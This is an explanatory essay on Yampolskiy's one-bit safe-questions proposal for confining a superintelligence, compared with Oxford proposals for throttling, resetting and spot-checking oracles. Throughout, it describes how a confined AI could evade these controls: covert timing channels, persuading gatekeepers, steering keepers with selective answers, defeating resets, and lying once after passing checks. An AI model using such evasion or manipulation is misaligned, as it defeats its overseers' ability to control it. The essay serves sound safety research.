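# Roman Yampolskiy's Safe-Questions Proposal for Confining a Superintelligence

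## Why the answers of a confined AI are a risk

Roman Yampolskiy's safe-questions proposal is a method for getting useful answers from a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, while giving it as little chance as possible to influence the people who read them. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, published it in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012). The system runs on a computer with no connection to the outside, and its keepers ask it only questions that have very short answers and that people could have answered on their own. The proposal is part of research on confinement, also called boxing or containment, which means keeping an AI system from exchanging unauthorised information with the outside, and which goes back to a problem about ordinary programs.

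### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) is about customers who run somebody else's program on private data. For example, a firm might need to give a rented tax calculator its payroll without letting the calculator's owner learn what anybody earns. Lampson's confinement problem is how to stop such a program from passing information to anyone except the customer who called it.

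Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious. A program with memory can store the data until its owner next calls it, or write the data to a file the owner can open. Less obviously, the owner must receive a copy of the bill, so a program can encode salaries in the last digits of the charge. A program can also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, which changes the speed of everything else on the machine, and a second program can read those changes as ones and zeros. Lampson called this last route a covert channel, meaning one that was not intended to carry information. He counted the bill as a legitimate channel because it is meant to inform the owner, even though it is not meant to include salaries.

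Total isolation would stop all of this, but Lampson thought it quite impractical. He proposed instead that a confined program should keep no memory between calls, and that the customer should determine what appears in the bill and in the load on the machine, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding dummy disk traffic. Where that is too inefficient, the customer can tolerate some leakage and limit it. Lampson estimated that a sufficiently rigid bill format would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, while eliminating it would take far more drastic measures. Erasing memory and limiting the number of bits both reappeared nearly forty years later in designs for questioning a superintelligence.

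Lampson began by setting aside the danger that a program can also harm its customer by not doing what its owner advertised. He saw no general technical remedy for this short of certifying the program, but took some comfort that a dissatisfied customer would at least have the faulty output as evidence. That is reasonable for a tax calculator, but with a superintelligence this danger becomes the central one, because the customer acts on the output, and a customer misled by it may never become dissatisfied.

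### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers discussed confinement in connection with the singularity, by which he meant a rapid succession of AI systems, each designing a more intelligent one, until they far exceed human intelligence. He suggested creating such systems inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak out. People would watch how they behaved there before deciding whether to give them access to the real world. Chalmers called this ideal the leakproof singularity but argued that it was unattainable, because a simulation is useless unless someone observes it, and observing it lets out information that affects the observer.

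The person observing a confined AI can also release it. A system able to talk to that person could describe the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save if released, and one far above the human level could use human psychology to work out which words would persuade them. Chalmers therefore added a second requirement, that information about people should not reach the system. He argued that even without any conversation, a system with access to human texts could model its observers and behave in whatever way would get it released. He still thought the ideal worth approximating with early systems, which people might hope to confine for a while. Developers now train large language models on enormous quantities of human writing, so they have given up the precaution of keeping out such information before building a superintelligence.

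Yampolskiy wrote his paper to formalise Chalmers's problem. He defines the AI confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an AI system to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the confinement authority has approved the exchange. The definition uses Lampson's vocabulary but differs from his problem in two ways. It covers information that leaks in as well as out, and the output no longer goes automatically to a customer with a right to it, because the authority must approve it first. The definition does not specify what the authority should approve, so a keeper who approves a disastrous message has not breached confinement in this sense. A rule about which questions to ask the system is an attempt to fill that gap.

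Yampolskiy claimed only that his protocol might delay the harm while letting people benefit from the system. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, praised the analysis but doubted Yampolskiy's view that the keepers should never release the AI, even with reason to think it benign. Chalmers reasoned that somebody will probably build an unconfined system sooner or later, and that it would be better for a benign one to come first. On either view, the keepers need the AI's output, whether to judge the system before releasing it or because they have no other reason to run it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), on confining AI of at least human ability, likewise starts from the expectation that prudent teams will test such a system heavily before they use it, which means that someone will read what it writes.

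### Through the wall or through the reader

A confined system could do harm by getting past the hardware and software around it, or it could stay confined and act on the world through the people who read its answers. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, Bloom and Multicore ask whether the keepers can prevent the system from interacting with the world, and whether they can prevent it from convincing them to let it out. The second question is a little too narrow. If an engineer builds a device from the system's plans without understanding what the device does, the system has affected the world without being let out.

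Safe questions address only the harm an AI could cause through the people who read its answers. The proposal still depends on the confinement being otherwise secure, which is a large assumption. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that four of its models had gained access to real outside systems during testing.

If the confinement holds, the AI is an oracle, the usual term for an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. But people consult an oracle to decide what to do, so every useful answer still changes what happens next through the actions people take.

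Free conversation makes this kind of influence easiest. In a long exchange, each reply can build on the last, the reader's messages reveal what persuades them, and the system can bring up matters nobody asked about. The system can also influence its keepers without deceiving them. One tactic that Bloom and Multicore list is to predict a disaster correctly, wait for it to happen, and then tell the keepers that they could have prevented it by opening the box. A keeper who checked every statement for truth would find nothing wrong with the prediction.

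### The AI-box experiments

The first attempt to test whether an AI could talk a determined gatekeeper into releasing it was a game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, kept meeting people who were certain that nothing an AI said could persuade them to let it out. In 2002 he offered to play the AI in a private text chat while one of these doubters played the gatekeeper. They would talk for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could refuse by any means, including stubbornness or dropping out of character. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay ten dollars in the first game, against Nathan Russell in March, and twenty in the second, against David McFadzean in July.

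Both let him out. Yudkowsky later played three more games, for stakes that reached thousands of dollars, and won one. Justin Corwin played another 26, with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. Bloom and Multicore report that he won many of them but not all.

The rules that Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game restrict the AI player in some ways and help him in others. He may not offer the other person real money or anything else outside the game, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count. But if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that he has provided one, and both must treat it as real. The AI player also supplies the result of any test that the gatekeeper claims to run. A sensible gatekeeper would first try to check the AI's work, but under these rules checking cannot expose a deception.

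The games are weak evidence. The players agreed never to reveal what went on in them, so nobody else can tell whether Yudkowsky's winning arguments would work on a trained guard or only on people who enjoy thinking about AI. There was no control group, and the gatekeepers chose themselves. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and Yampolskiy, who had good reason to want them to be sound, judged the experiments unscientific and designed to show that confinement is impossible. The games do refute the claim that nobody with a firm resolution could ever give way, since a single case is enough for that, but they don't show how often it would happen.

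### What current models can do

Better measurements now exist, though of a milder kind of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or one of several leading AI models. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

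Compared with that control group, the AI persuaders shifted opinion by about 13 points. Ordinary members of the public shifted it by 4.7 points, and professional canvassers, who had a median of about 10,000 career conversations, shifted it by 6.9. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted it by 8.3 points after choosing the topics themselves and spending about eight paid hours on research. Two further coaching sessions, in which the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, did not significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

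One result of the study bears on proposals to shorten an AI's answers. The unrestricted models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models lost their advantage over the coached debaters (the estimated difference was zero, give or take 1.7 points). The number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across all the groups, human and AI, that number correlated closely with persuasive effect. Whether the claims were true seems to have mattered much less. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was nearly unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

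Shorter answers make an AI less persuasive, at least down to about fifty words, but the restricted models were still as persuasive as the best-prepared people in the study.

These figures are not the odds that a guard would open the box. The participants were paid volunteers with no duty to resist, and moving someone 13 points on a policy question is much less than getting them to break a rule they have sworn to keep. Among participants whom the team surveyed again, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about elections but much less so about confinement, where a guard needs to be convinced only for as long as it takes to act. The study also used models from 2025 and early 2026, and there is little reason to expect a superintelligence to be less persuasive in the same fourteen minutes.

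### Measuring an answer in bits

If longer answers leave more room for influence, it helps to measure their length in bits rather than words. A bit is the information in one choice between two possibilities, so a yes-or-no answer carries one bit. If a chemist asks which of eight compounds to test first, the answer carries three bits, because three such choices narrow the eight compounds to four, then two, then one. In general, *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ different answers.

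The measure also applies to covert channels. Suppose an oracle may answer only yes or no but can choose to answer after one, two, three or four minutes. The choice of timing adds two bits to the one bit in the answer, so the oracle can send eight possible messages when its keepers believe they have allowed only two. To limit it to one bit, they would have to release every answer at a fixed time.

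On this scale, even the restricted persuaders of 2026 could convey a lot of information. A 55-word reply drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can carry up to about 730 bits. Grammar and sense rule out most of the combinations, but those that remain can still carry far more information than a single yes or no. Yampolskiy's safe questions, and the throttling of answers that Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom proposed in the same year, would limit an AI to a tiny fraction of that.

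## Yampolskiy's case: questions people could answer themselves

Yampolskiy's protocol allows a confined superintelligence exactly one bit per answer. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) recounts that he ranked the ways of communicating with such a system, from unrestricted conversation to no communication, and chose a level in between. A system that never answers is useless, but he argued that open-ended questions invite social engineering, which means getting people to do something by persuading, deceiving or pressuring them.

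### The rules

Yampolskiy defines a safe question as one that a person could answer without help from the superintelligence. This definition alone would allow questions with very long answers, since people can design power stations and write tax codes themselves. The protocol therefore also requires that each question have only two possible answers, both equally likely, so the AI can tell its keepers only yes or no.

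Yampolskiy suggests that a group of experts review each question to make sure it is safe. The keepers then deal with the AI only through unintelligent programs, which handle the questions and all supervision and maintenance, and which have no option to release it. The gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game lost by typing that the AI was released, which a program that can only pass a question in and one bit out cannot do.

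A critic on an online forum objected that an AI could also exploit an unintelligent program. That is a fair worry about complicated software, where an AI that finds a bug doesn't need to persuade anybody. But a program that forwards a single bit can be short enough for people to check line by line. A harder problem is that the organisation running the project can install a program that lets more through, so it keeps the power to release the AI even though the rule takes that power away from whoever reads the answers.

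### Two candidate cures

Yampolskiy's main example is a scientist with two potential cures for cancer. Each would take about three years of hard work to develop and test without the AI, and the scientist thinks they are about equally likely to work. The scientist asks the AI which to try first.

Yampolskiy gives three reasons for calling this safe. The two answers are equally likely to be correct. The scientist could find the answer without the AI, so its help will "only speed up progress but in no way change the outcome", as if the scientist had made a very lucky guess on a multiple-choice test. A one-bit answer also leaves little room for a hidden message.

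Suppose that exactly one candidate works and that the scientist can test only one at a time. If the AI names the right one, the cure arrives after three years. If it names the wrong one, the cure takes six years, because the scientist has to test both. Choosing by coin toss would lead to a cure in 4.5 years on average, so a right answer saves a year and a half and a wrong one adds the same amount.

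With eight candidates, the AI needs three bits to name one. If the scientist tests them in random order, the cure comes on average halfway between fourth and fifth place, so finding it takes an average of 13.5 years. With a right answer, it still takes three. After a wrong answer, the scientist spends three years testing a dud and then an average of 12 more finding the cure among the other seven, for a total of 15. The potential saving has grown to 10.5 years, but a wrong answer still adds only 1.5. In a random order, the scientist would have had an even chance of testing that dud before the cure anyway, so the wrong answer adds, on average, only half of the three years the test takes.

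| Candidates | Bits | Average years, random order | Years after a right answer | Average years after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 13.5 | 3 | 15 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,537.5 | 3 | 1,539 |

Strictly, the protocol fits only the case of two candidates. For a longer list, the keepers could follow it by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, each with two equally likely answers, that halve the list each time. The rule limits what the AI can convey in each answer, and critics have since argued about what it could convey over many answers.

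A wrong answer does little harm only if the scientist asks just which candidate to try first. If the scientist asked the AI to rank all eight, there would be 40,320 possible answers, which takes a little over 15 bits, and a hostile AI could put the cure last. The search would then last 24 years, 10.5 more than a random order would take on average. The same could happen if the scientist asked the AI for a new suggestion after every failure. Short answers therefore limit how long a hostile AI can delay the cure, as well as what it can hide in them.

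The example also depends on exactly one candidate working. If each had an independent one-in-two chance, both would work a quarter of the time and neither would a quarter of the time. The order would matter only in the remaining half of cases, so a perfect answer would save nine months on average instead of eighteen. In the other half, the AI could name either candidate and no later test would show that it had chosen badly. It could therefore use the bit to send a very small message of its own, and the scientist would have no way to notice.

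A laboratory with money for two teams could test both candidates at once and have its cure in three years without consulting the superintelligence. Such questions are worth asking when people have more options than they can afford to pursue.

### When the advice is worth following

The scientist does not need to trust the AI very much. With *N* candidates, a right answer saves 1.5 × (*N* − 1) years and a wrong answer adds 1.5. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, following it saves time on average when *p* × (*N* − 1) is greater than 1 − *p*, which simplifies to *p* > 1/*N*. The AI therefore only has to be right more often than a random pick would be. It must be right more than half the time with two candidates, and more than one time in eight with eight. An AI with a 20 per cent chance of picking the cure out of eight would still shorten the average search from 13.5 years to 12.6.

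*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) applies the same rule to a simple game. A prize lies behind one of *N* doors, and the player may open only one. An oracle knows where the prize is but may be friendly or hostile, and the player cannot evaluate its advice. The player should follow the advice if the probability that the oracle is friendly exceeds 1/*N*. With eight doors, a player who thinks the oracle is 85 per cent likely to be hostile should still open the door it names, because the 15 per cent chance that it is friendly is higher than the one-in-eight chance of guessing correctly.

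Miller and colleagues treat the doors as a special case that teaches little about handling a dangerous adviser. They propose training chess programs to advise a weaker player, some to help the player win and others to make the player lose, without telling the player which kind is advising. A bad move can lose a sound position, so following the advice blindly is usually unwise. A hostile adviser must recommend moves that look good and turn out badly only later, and it may first give some strong advice to gain the player's trust. An AI consulted about many pairs of cures could use the same tactic. A long run of correct answers raises the estimate of *p*, but it cannot show that the AI would also answer correctly when it had the most to gain from a wrong answer.

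Yampolskiy's condition that the answers be equally likely means that the scientist, like the player with the doors, has no better guess to give up. If the scientist were instead 80 per cent confident in one of the two candidates, trying that one first would take 3.6 years on average. It would then make sense to switch to the other candidate on the AI's advice only if the AI were right more than 80 per cent of the time. Always following an AI that was always wrong would add 2.4 years to the average, compared with 1.5 years when the candidates are equally likely.

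All these calculations measure only delay. They assume that a candidate that fails does no other harm, and critics have attacked the proposal for this assumption.

### Testing the definition

Equal odds are the least important of the conditions for safety. Bad advice does more harm as the odds become less equal, but the increase is gradual. With odds of 55 to 45, a wrong answer wastes 1.65 years. But requiring equal odds excludes the questions on which experts are confident and mistaken, where a superintelligence might have most to teach.

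The other two conditions are both necessary. The limit on length stops the keepers from asking for the complete design of a power station, which people can produce unaided but which is long enough to hide almost anything. The requirement that people could find the answer themselves stops them from asking whether a new AI would stay harmless once released. That answer is one bit, and experts might well think yes and no equally likely, but nobody could discover a lie until it was too late.

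Even so, a question that people *could* answer themselves protects them only if they check the AI's answer. In the cancer example they do, because the AI's answer decides which trial comes first and the trial then shows whether the candidate works. Engineers can also check for themselves whether a bridge design has a dangerous flaw, so a question about this meets the definition too. But if they accept the AI's assurance and skip the inspection, being able to inspect the design doesn't protect anyone. The definition would be safer if it required people to check regardless of what the AI answers.

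It also has no time limit. One team working through 1,024 candidates in random order would need more than 1,500 years on average, so it is hard to say that people could have found the result unaided. This is awkward for the proposal, because the longer people would take without the AI, the more useful its help is and the less it means to say they could have managed alone.

The scientist and the reviewing experts judge whether two answers are equally likely, and their judgement describes their own knowledge. The AI may already be nearly certain which cure works. A panel that knew more would often find one option more likely and reject the question, so ignorance makes questions easier to approve. Rough equality is good enough for the arithmetic, since odds of 55 to 45 make little difference. But experts who cannot tell which of two drugs works may also be unable to tell which has the worse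 side effects, and judging the odds equal does not require them to find out.

### Whether useful questions qualify

The forum critic's main objection was that he could not see how anyone would construct a nontrivial question that met all the conditions. The conditions are in tension, because if people can work out for themselves which of two answers is right, they would probably do so without asking the superintelligence.

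The best reply is that many research problems resemble the cancer example. Researchers often work through a list of options that people have already drawn up, each expensive to try but easy to judge once tried. Chemists choose which compound to synthesise next, mathematicians which of two lines of attack to attempt, and salvage crews which half of a search area to cover first. The AI affects only the order in which people try the options, and people find out that an answer was bad by doing the work. The arithmetic suggests that such advice could be very valuable, because each further bit roughly doubles the time a right answer saves, while a wrong one still wastes 1.5 years on average.

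That reply answers the charge of triviality, but it leaves out most of what people would want from a superintelligence. An AI restricted in this way could not propose a cure that nobody has thought of, only choose between two already on a list. Good questions for an oracle are not easy to think of under other designs either. One forum competition, *Contest*, offered $1,000 for them and asked entrants to specify how long each episode would last and how to calculate the outcome. The prize suggests that the organiser did not already have enough good questions, though it does not prove that they are scarce.

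The critic also doubted that the rules would last, since a determined superintelligence could lead people to relax them gradually. Sotala and Yampolskiy give reasons to take this seriously. They describe the worry that doctors who come to trust an expert system such as APACHE, which gives medical advice, will follow its recommendations automatically and find them hard to challenge. They also relay the argument that a person close to death might rationally set a dangerous AI free if even a small chance of rescue seemed better than none. The scientist's cancer patients are in that position. If they learned that the AI had picked the right drug ten times in a row, they might reasonably ask why nobody would let it design one. The AI's correct answers would be enough to create this pressure, even if it never said anything persuasive.

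### Yampolskiy's later views on control

Yampolskiy believed his communication protocol to be "verifiably secure against information leaking", even if the AI had a full description of it. Simple counting supports a narrow version of this claim, since a correctly built program that releases only a yes or a no, at a fixed time, lets through one bit however intelligent the AI is. This does not guarantee that the answer is true or that the AI cannot find another way out of the machine. In the same paper, he called long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hoped to give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

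His later work is more pessimistic. In 2015, Sotala and Yampolskiy reported a consensus that constraints imposed from outside might gain time with less advanced systems but are useless against truly superintelligent ones. They still favoured developing confinement software that is cheap and easy to use, in case a project produced a powerful AI unexpectedly and had not invested in security. But they warned that it could lead researchers to believe, wrongly, that they had done their duty. In 2020, Miller and colleagues called the oracle approach "only moderately promising" and expected it to work for a short period at best. Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) collected arguments from several fields that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled.

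Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine in an interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his reasoning. A guarantee of permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs and to acquire none for a hundred years or more, because a mistake that ends humanity allows no second attempt. Formal verification, or mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, can approach certainty but never reach it, least of all for a system that rewrites itself. Such a system could also store parts of its code out in the world, where no proof would cover them.

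He repeated the conclusion in 2026. In April, according to The Singju Post's (2026) interview summary, he argued that humanity has already lost the battle for control over superintelligence and should turn to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. In September, the host of the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) asked when he began to realise that the problem might go beyond engineering, and he replied that it had taken him almost a decade. The description of the episode, *Don't Build Gods*, presents controllable superintelligence as a misguided goal.

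The perpetual motion argument is weaker against the one-bit protocol than against control in general. The program that passes on the answer can be simple and does not rewrite itself, so engineers could come much closer to verifying it than to verifying the AI. An AI limited to one-bit answers also could not easily store its code outside, since even one kilobyte would take about 8,000 answers. But the argument still applies to everything else the protocol relies on, including the rest of the machine and the people who maintain it over the years.

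Yampolskiy's later position is therefore compatible with the protocol's aim, which was always only delay, but it undermines his original reason for wanting that delay. In 2012 he wanted the extra time to find a permanent way to make superintelligence safe, and he now argues that no such way exists. On his present view, the best use of any time gained would be to persuade developers not to build the system.

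## Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's case: short answers as one precaution among several

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, researchers at the University of Oxford, also wanted to shorten an AI's answers, but they expected less from doing so. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), they surveyed ways of controlling an oracle. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, and that no method of control was good enough on its own.

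### Capability, motivation and checks

Capability control limits what an oracle can do. It includes physical barriers, such as a sealed room and no network connection, and limits on what the oracle may learn and say. Motivational control means building the oracle so that it aims to stay confined and answer truthfully. Checks are meant to detect misbehavior. The oracle's keepers can mix in questions whose answers they already know, leave something it would value where it must not go, or give the same problem to several AIs of different designs and look for disagreements.

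Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted every project to use physical controls but did not think them sufficient. A limit on output is not sufficient either, because an oracle can keep to one word per answer and still choose the word for a bad reason. For example, an oracle whose goal is to answer as accurately as possible would benefit from more computing power, so it has a reason to favour answers that lead people to build more computers, even if some of those answers are wrong. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI* (2013), Armstrong also warned that people might become dependent on an oracle. Short answers make social engineering harder but don't prevent dependence.

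Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found motivational control potentially promising but poorly understood. In one of their examples, a moral rule allows an AI to painlessly kill someone who would die within a microsecond anyway, if some other good comes of it. If the AI could redefine a thousand years as one second, this reasonable-sounding rule would cover anyone with less than about nine hours to live.

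Several imperfect layers can protect better than one. If the box, the oracle's goals and the checks each failed independently one time in ten, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. But the failures would probably be linked, because an oracle with bad goals would also look for weaknesses in the box and try to pass the checks.

### Which questions to ask

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted keepers to consider what people would do with the answers when choosing questions. They thought the questions should be narrow, and the answers should be checkable and not disrupt society. They also thought people should be able to undo anything they do on the oracle's advice.

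In a discussion under Armstrong's forum post *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*, one commenter illustrated the danger of broad questions by imagining asking an oracle how to minimize future human deaths and receiving a DNA sequence to insert into one's own genome. Anything that quickly killed everyone and prevented further births would satisfy the request, since people who are never born cannot die.

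Even a true one-bit answer can cause disruption. If an oracle says that a certain bank will fail this month and the news gets out, depositors will withdraw their money, and the bank may fail as a result. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) calls this problem performativity, meaning that the oracle's advice changes the outcome it is about. Checking the prediction would not help, because it would turn out to be correct.

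The bank question could pass Yampolskiy's test. It has two answers, experts might think them equally likely, and people could find out which is right without the AI by waiting a month. His conditions largely leave out what happens once people hear the answer.

In January 2012, Armstrong posted *Safe questions to ask an Oracle*, asking forum readers for more ideas on behalf of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. One reader suggested adding an instruction to the question that the oracle use no more than 100 kilowatt-hours of energy. Someone replied that this was enough energy to create a second system, which could do the rest of the work and bring back the answer. Safety instructions in a question therefore need to be defined as carefully as those in the oracle's goals.

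### Throttling and the reset

Throttling means limiting how much an oracle may say in each answer. In a strict version, the oracle may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". The third option is useful when a question rests on a false assumption, because either "yes" or "no" would mislead the oracle's keepers. It also raises the capacity of each answer from one bit to about 1.58 bits, the base-2 logarithm of three.

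The keepers learn anything complicated by splitting it into many short questions. Engineers who wanted a better valve would draw up alternatives themselves instead of asking for a design, then ask questions such as whether steel would outlast brass or whether a second spring would reduce leaks. Twenty such answers can distinguish about 3.5 billion combinations. A 55-word reply can carry up to about 730 bits, and matching that capacity would take at least 461 short answers.

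Much of the protection comes from people writing all the questions. The oracle cannot change the subject, flatter anyone or bring up a disaster that only it could prevent. It can still steer the engineers, for instance by answering "undetermined" whenever they approach a design it does not want them to build. Because throttling limits each answer separately, the engineers also need to examine the finished valve, which may contain a flaw that no single answer would reveal.

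The philosopher Toby Ord suggested resetting the oracle to its starting state after each answer. The oracle then can't remember who has been asking, what persuaded them or what it told them. This makes it harder for it to carry out a plan over many conversations. Lampson had proposed the same for confined programs in 1973.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a reset would help only with certain kinds of AI, and that an oracle could get around it in many ways. One way is to learn its earlier answers from later parts of a split question. If the engineers ask where to put the spring, given that steel is better than brass, they reveal what the oracle answered before the reset. The reset also doesn't change the oracle's goals. If those goals include events after the reset, the oracle still has a reason to act now to help later copies of itself.

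### Checking a random sample

A more cautious option is to ask only questions that people could in theory answer themselves. People then work out the answers to a random sample of these questions, and if even one of the oracle's answers to them is false, they reject all of its answers.

The keepers should collect all the answers before they draw the sample, so that the oracle cannot know which ones they will check. They should also finish checking before anyone acts on the answers, because a false answer could do harm before they catch it.

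Suppose the keepers check 1,000 answers and find no errors. If the oracle's error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent. They can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

An error rate of 0.3 per cent would be acceptable for light bulbs, but in 10,000 answers it means 30 false ones, and a hostile oracle may need only one. If one of the 10,000 is false, checking 1,000 gives a 10 per cent chance of catching it. If ten are false, the chance of catching at least one rises to 65 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a single false answer, people would need to check 9,500, which would leave little need for the oracle.

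Rejecting everything after one false answer gives an oracle more to lose by lying. An oracle that wants people to keep using it might not risk all 10,000 answers to lie in one. But an oracle that can get what it wants from a single lie would probably accept a 90 per cent chance of success. The threat therefore works only on an oracle with the right motives, and the keepers don't know its motives.

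The rule also penalises honest mistakes. An oracle that errs at random, on average once in 1,000 answers, has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one error in a sample of 1,000, and the keepers would then throw away all its work. Allowing one or two errors would save the useful oracle, but it would also let a hostile one pass off a lie as a mistake.

The work needed to check answers also limits the method. Checking 1,000 calculations may be feasible, but if each check took three years of laboratory work, as in Yampolskiy's cancer example, a sample of that size would take 3,000 years of work.

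### The two proposals compared

Both proposals include a test of whether people could answer the question themselves. Yampolskiy uses it to limit what is at stake, while Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom use it so that people can check the answer.

| | Yampolskiy | Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Questions allowed | Those that people could answer unaided, with two equally likely answers | Narrow, checkable, reversible and not socially disruptive; for random checks, only those that people could in theory answer |
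| Length of answers | One bit | "Yes", "no" or "undetermined" when throttled, about 1.58 bits |
| Use of many questions | No special rule for a series | Complex questions split into many short ones, with a possible reset after each |
| Role of checking | Experts review the questions; no rule requires checking the answers | People verify a random sample and reject everything if one answer is false |
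| Reliance on the AI's motives | None for the limit on output | Motivational control is an extra layer, and the threat of rejection depends on what the oracle wants |
| Claimed security | Secure against information leaks, though it may only delay harm | Safer than an unrestricted AI, but still potentially dangerous |

The methods would work better together. Random checks would supply the verification that Yampolskiy's definition leaves out. His limit on the stakes would matter most for the 9,000 unchecked answers, because a false one would usually do nothing worse than waste time. The combination would still be weak against a question like the one about the bank, so the keepers would also need the Oxford rules about consequences.

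### Whether an oracle is an easier problem

Yudkowsky had criticised oracles in general four years earlier, in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He argued that a system which only answered questions would still need goals to decide how to think, though people who proposed oracles usually told him it would need none. Even someone who tells a stranger the time must first have acquired a watch and learned to look at it. A superintelligent oracle would have to gather information, pick one answer from a vast number of possibilities and probably improve its own program. All of this requires a powerful search for whatever works, which can find solutions that nobody wanted. For example, the oracle might fill the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions, because it could answer those quickly.

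Yudkowsky also doubted that programmers could simply tell an oracle to affect the world only through its answers. Even a spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on objects outside the room, so an AI cannot obey an order to have no other effects. The programmers would have to define which effects count and what they mean by a question. He argued that making an oracle safe would require solving hard parts of the problem of Friendly AI, his term for an AI whose goals are good for humanity, though he did not claim that an oracle was impossible.

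Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that confinement and accuracy are strictly simpler problems than general AI safety. They also thought designers have more tools for controlling an AI in a box, since capability control mostly depends on the box and many kinds of motivational control work better inside one. Armstrong's forum post presents the case as a parable. A moderator asks Hitler and Gandhi what they would want an autonomous superintelligence to do, and each begins an endless list that the other would reject. When the moderator asks what they would want from an oracle, they say together that it should stay in its box and answer accurately.

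The parable shows that people with opposed values could agree on how an oracle should behave. It doesn't show that anyone could build one, or that its answers would be harmless. In the comments on *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*, one reader imagined a manufacturer asking an oracle how to make paperclips. The oracle replies with the design of a machine that would turn everything into paperclips. When the manufacturer asks for a method he would be willing to use, the oracle gives him a design for another such machine that looks innocent.

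Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom are right that making an oracle safe is no harder than making a superintelligence safe in general. Anyone who could make a free superintelligence safe could also tell it to stay in a box and answer questions. Limiting the oracle to short answers makes the problem easier still, because an oracle that only reports which of two designs is stronger does not need to understand what people value. But Yudkowsky's argument about goals still applies, since more computing power could serve an oracle's goals however short its answers were.

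Researchers still disagree about whether answering questions requires goals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a question-answering system in a persistent world as an agent whose actions are text. Even if its only goal were to predict accurately, it would have an incentive to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues take the opposite view in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose Scientist AI, a system that would form theories about the world and use them to compute the probabilities of answers, with no persistent goals and no awareness of its own situation. They acknowledge that it might still become an agent, by accident or because someone modified it. If they can prevent that, Yudkowsky was wrong to think a powerful oracle must have goals of its own.

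### What other developers would do

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried that competition would favor developers who took fewer precautions. A team that splits each design into hundreds of questions and checks 1,000 answers by hand will be slower than a rival that asks for the whole design. Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that if human review takes up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only make the process twice as fast. Removing the human reviewers removes that limit. Gwern also expects AIs that act for themselves to become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from and which experiments to run.

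Fear of accidents might hold some companies back. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, thought it would restrain established firms more than startups, which need a way to overtake them. He pointed to algorithmic trading, where firms let software handle enormous sums even though a fault cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012.

Even a team that accepted every delay would not stop anyone else from building an unconfined AI. A reader who answered Armstrong's request in *Safe questions to ask an Oracle* objected that building one AI that doesn't destroy the world is not enough to save it. Success might even make matters worse, because building one oracle would be evidence that others could exist, as *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* observes.

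Armstrong hoped that a safe oracle could help people design a safe unconfined AI. He thought this more plausible than people solving the problem unaided in time, because they are much better at correcting errors than at preventing them. But the question of how to build a safe superintelligence is broad, its answer would be very hard to check, and acting on that answer may be irreversible. The question therefore breaks the Oxford rules, and it also fails Yampolskiy's test if people cannot find the answer alone. The keepers could instead ask about small parts of the problem, such as which of two approaches to a proof looks more promising, and check the resulting proof themselves. This would help, but it would be slow, and the team would have to finish before a less careful rival did.

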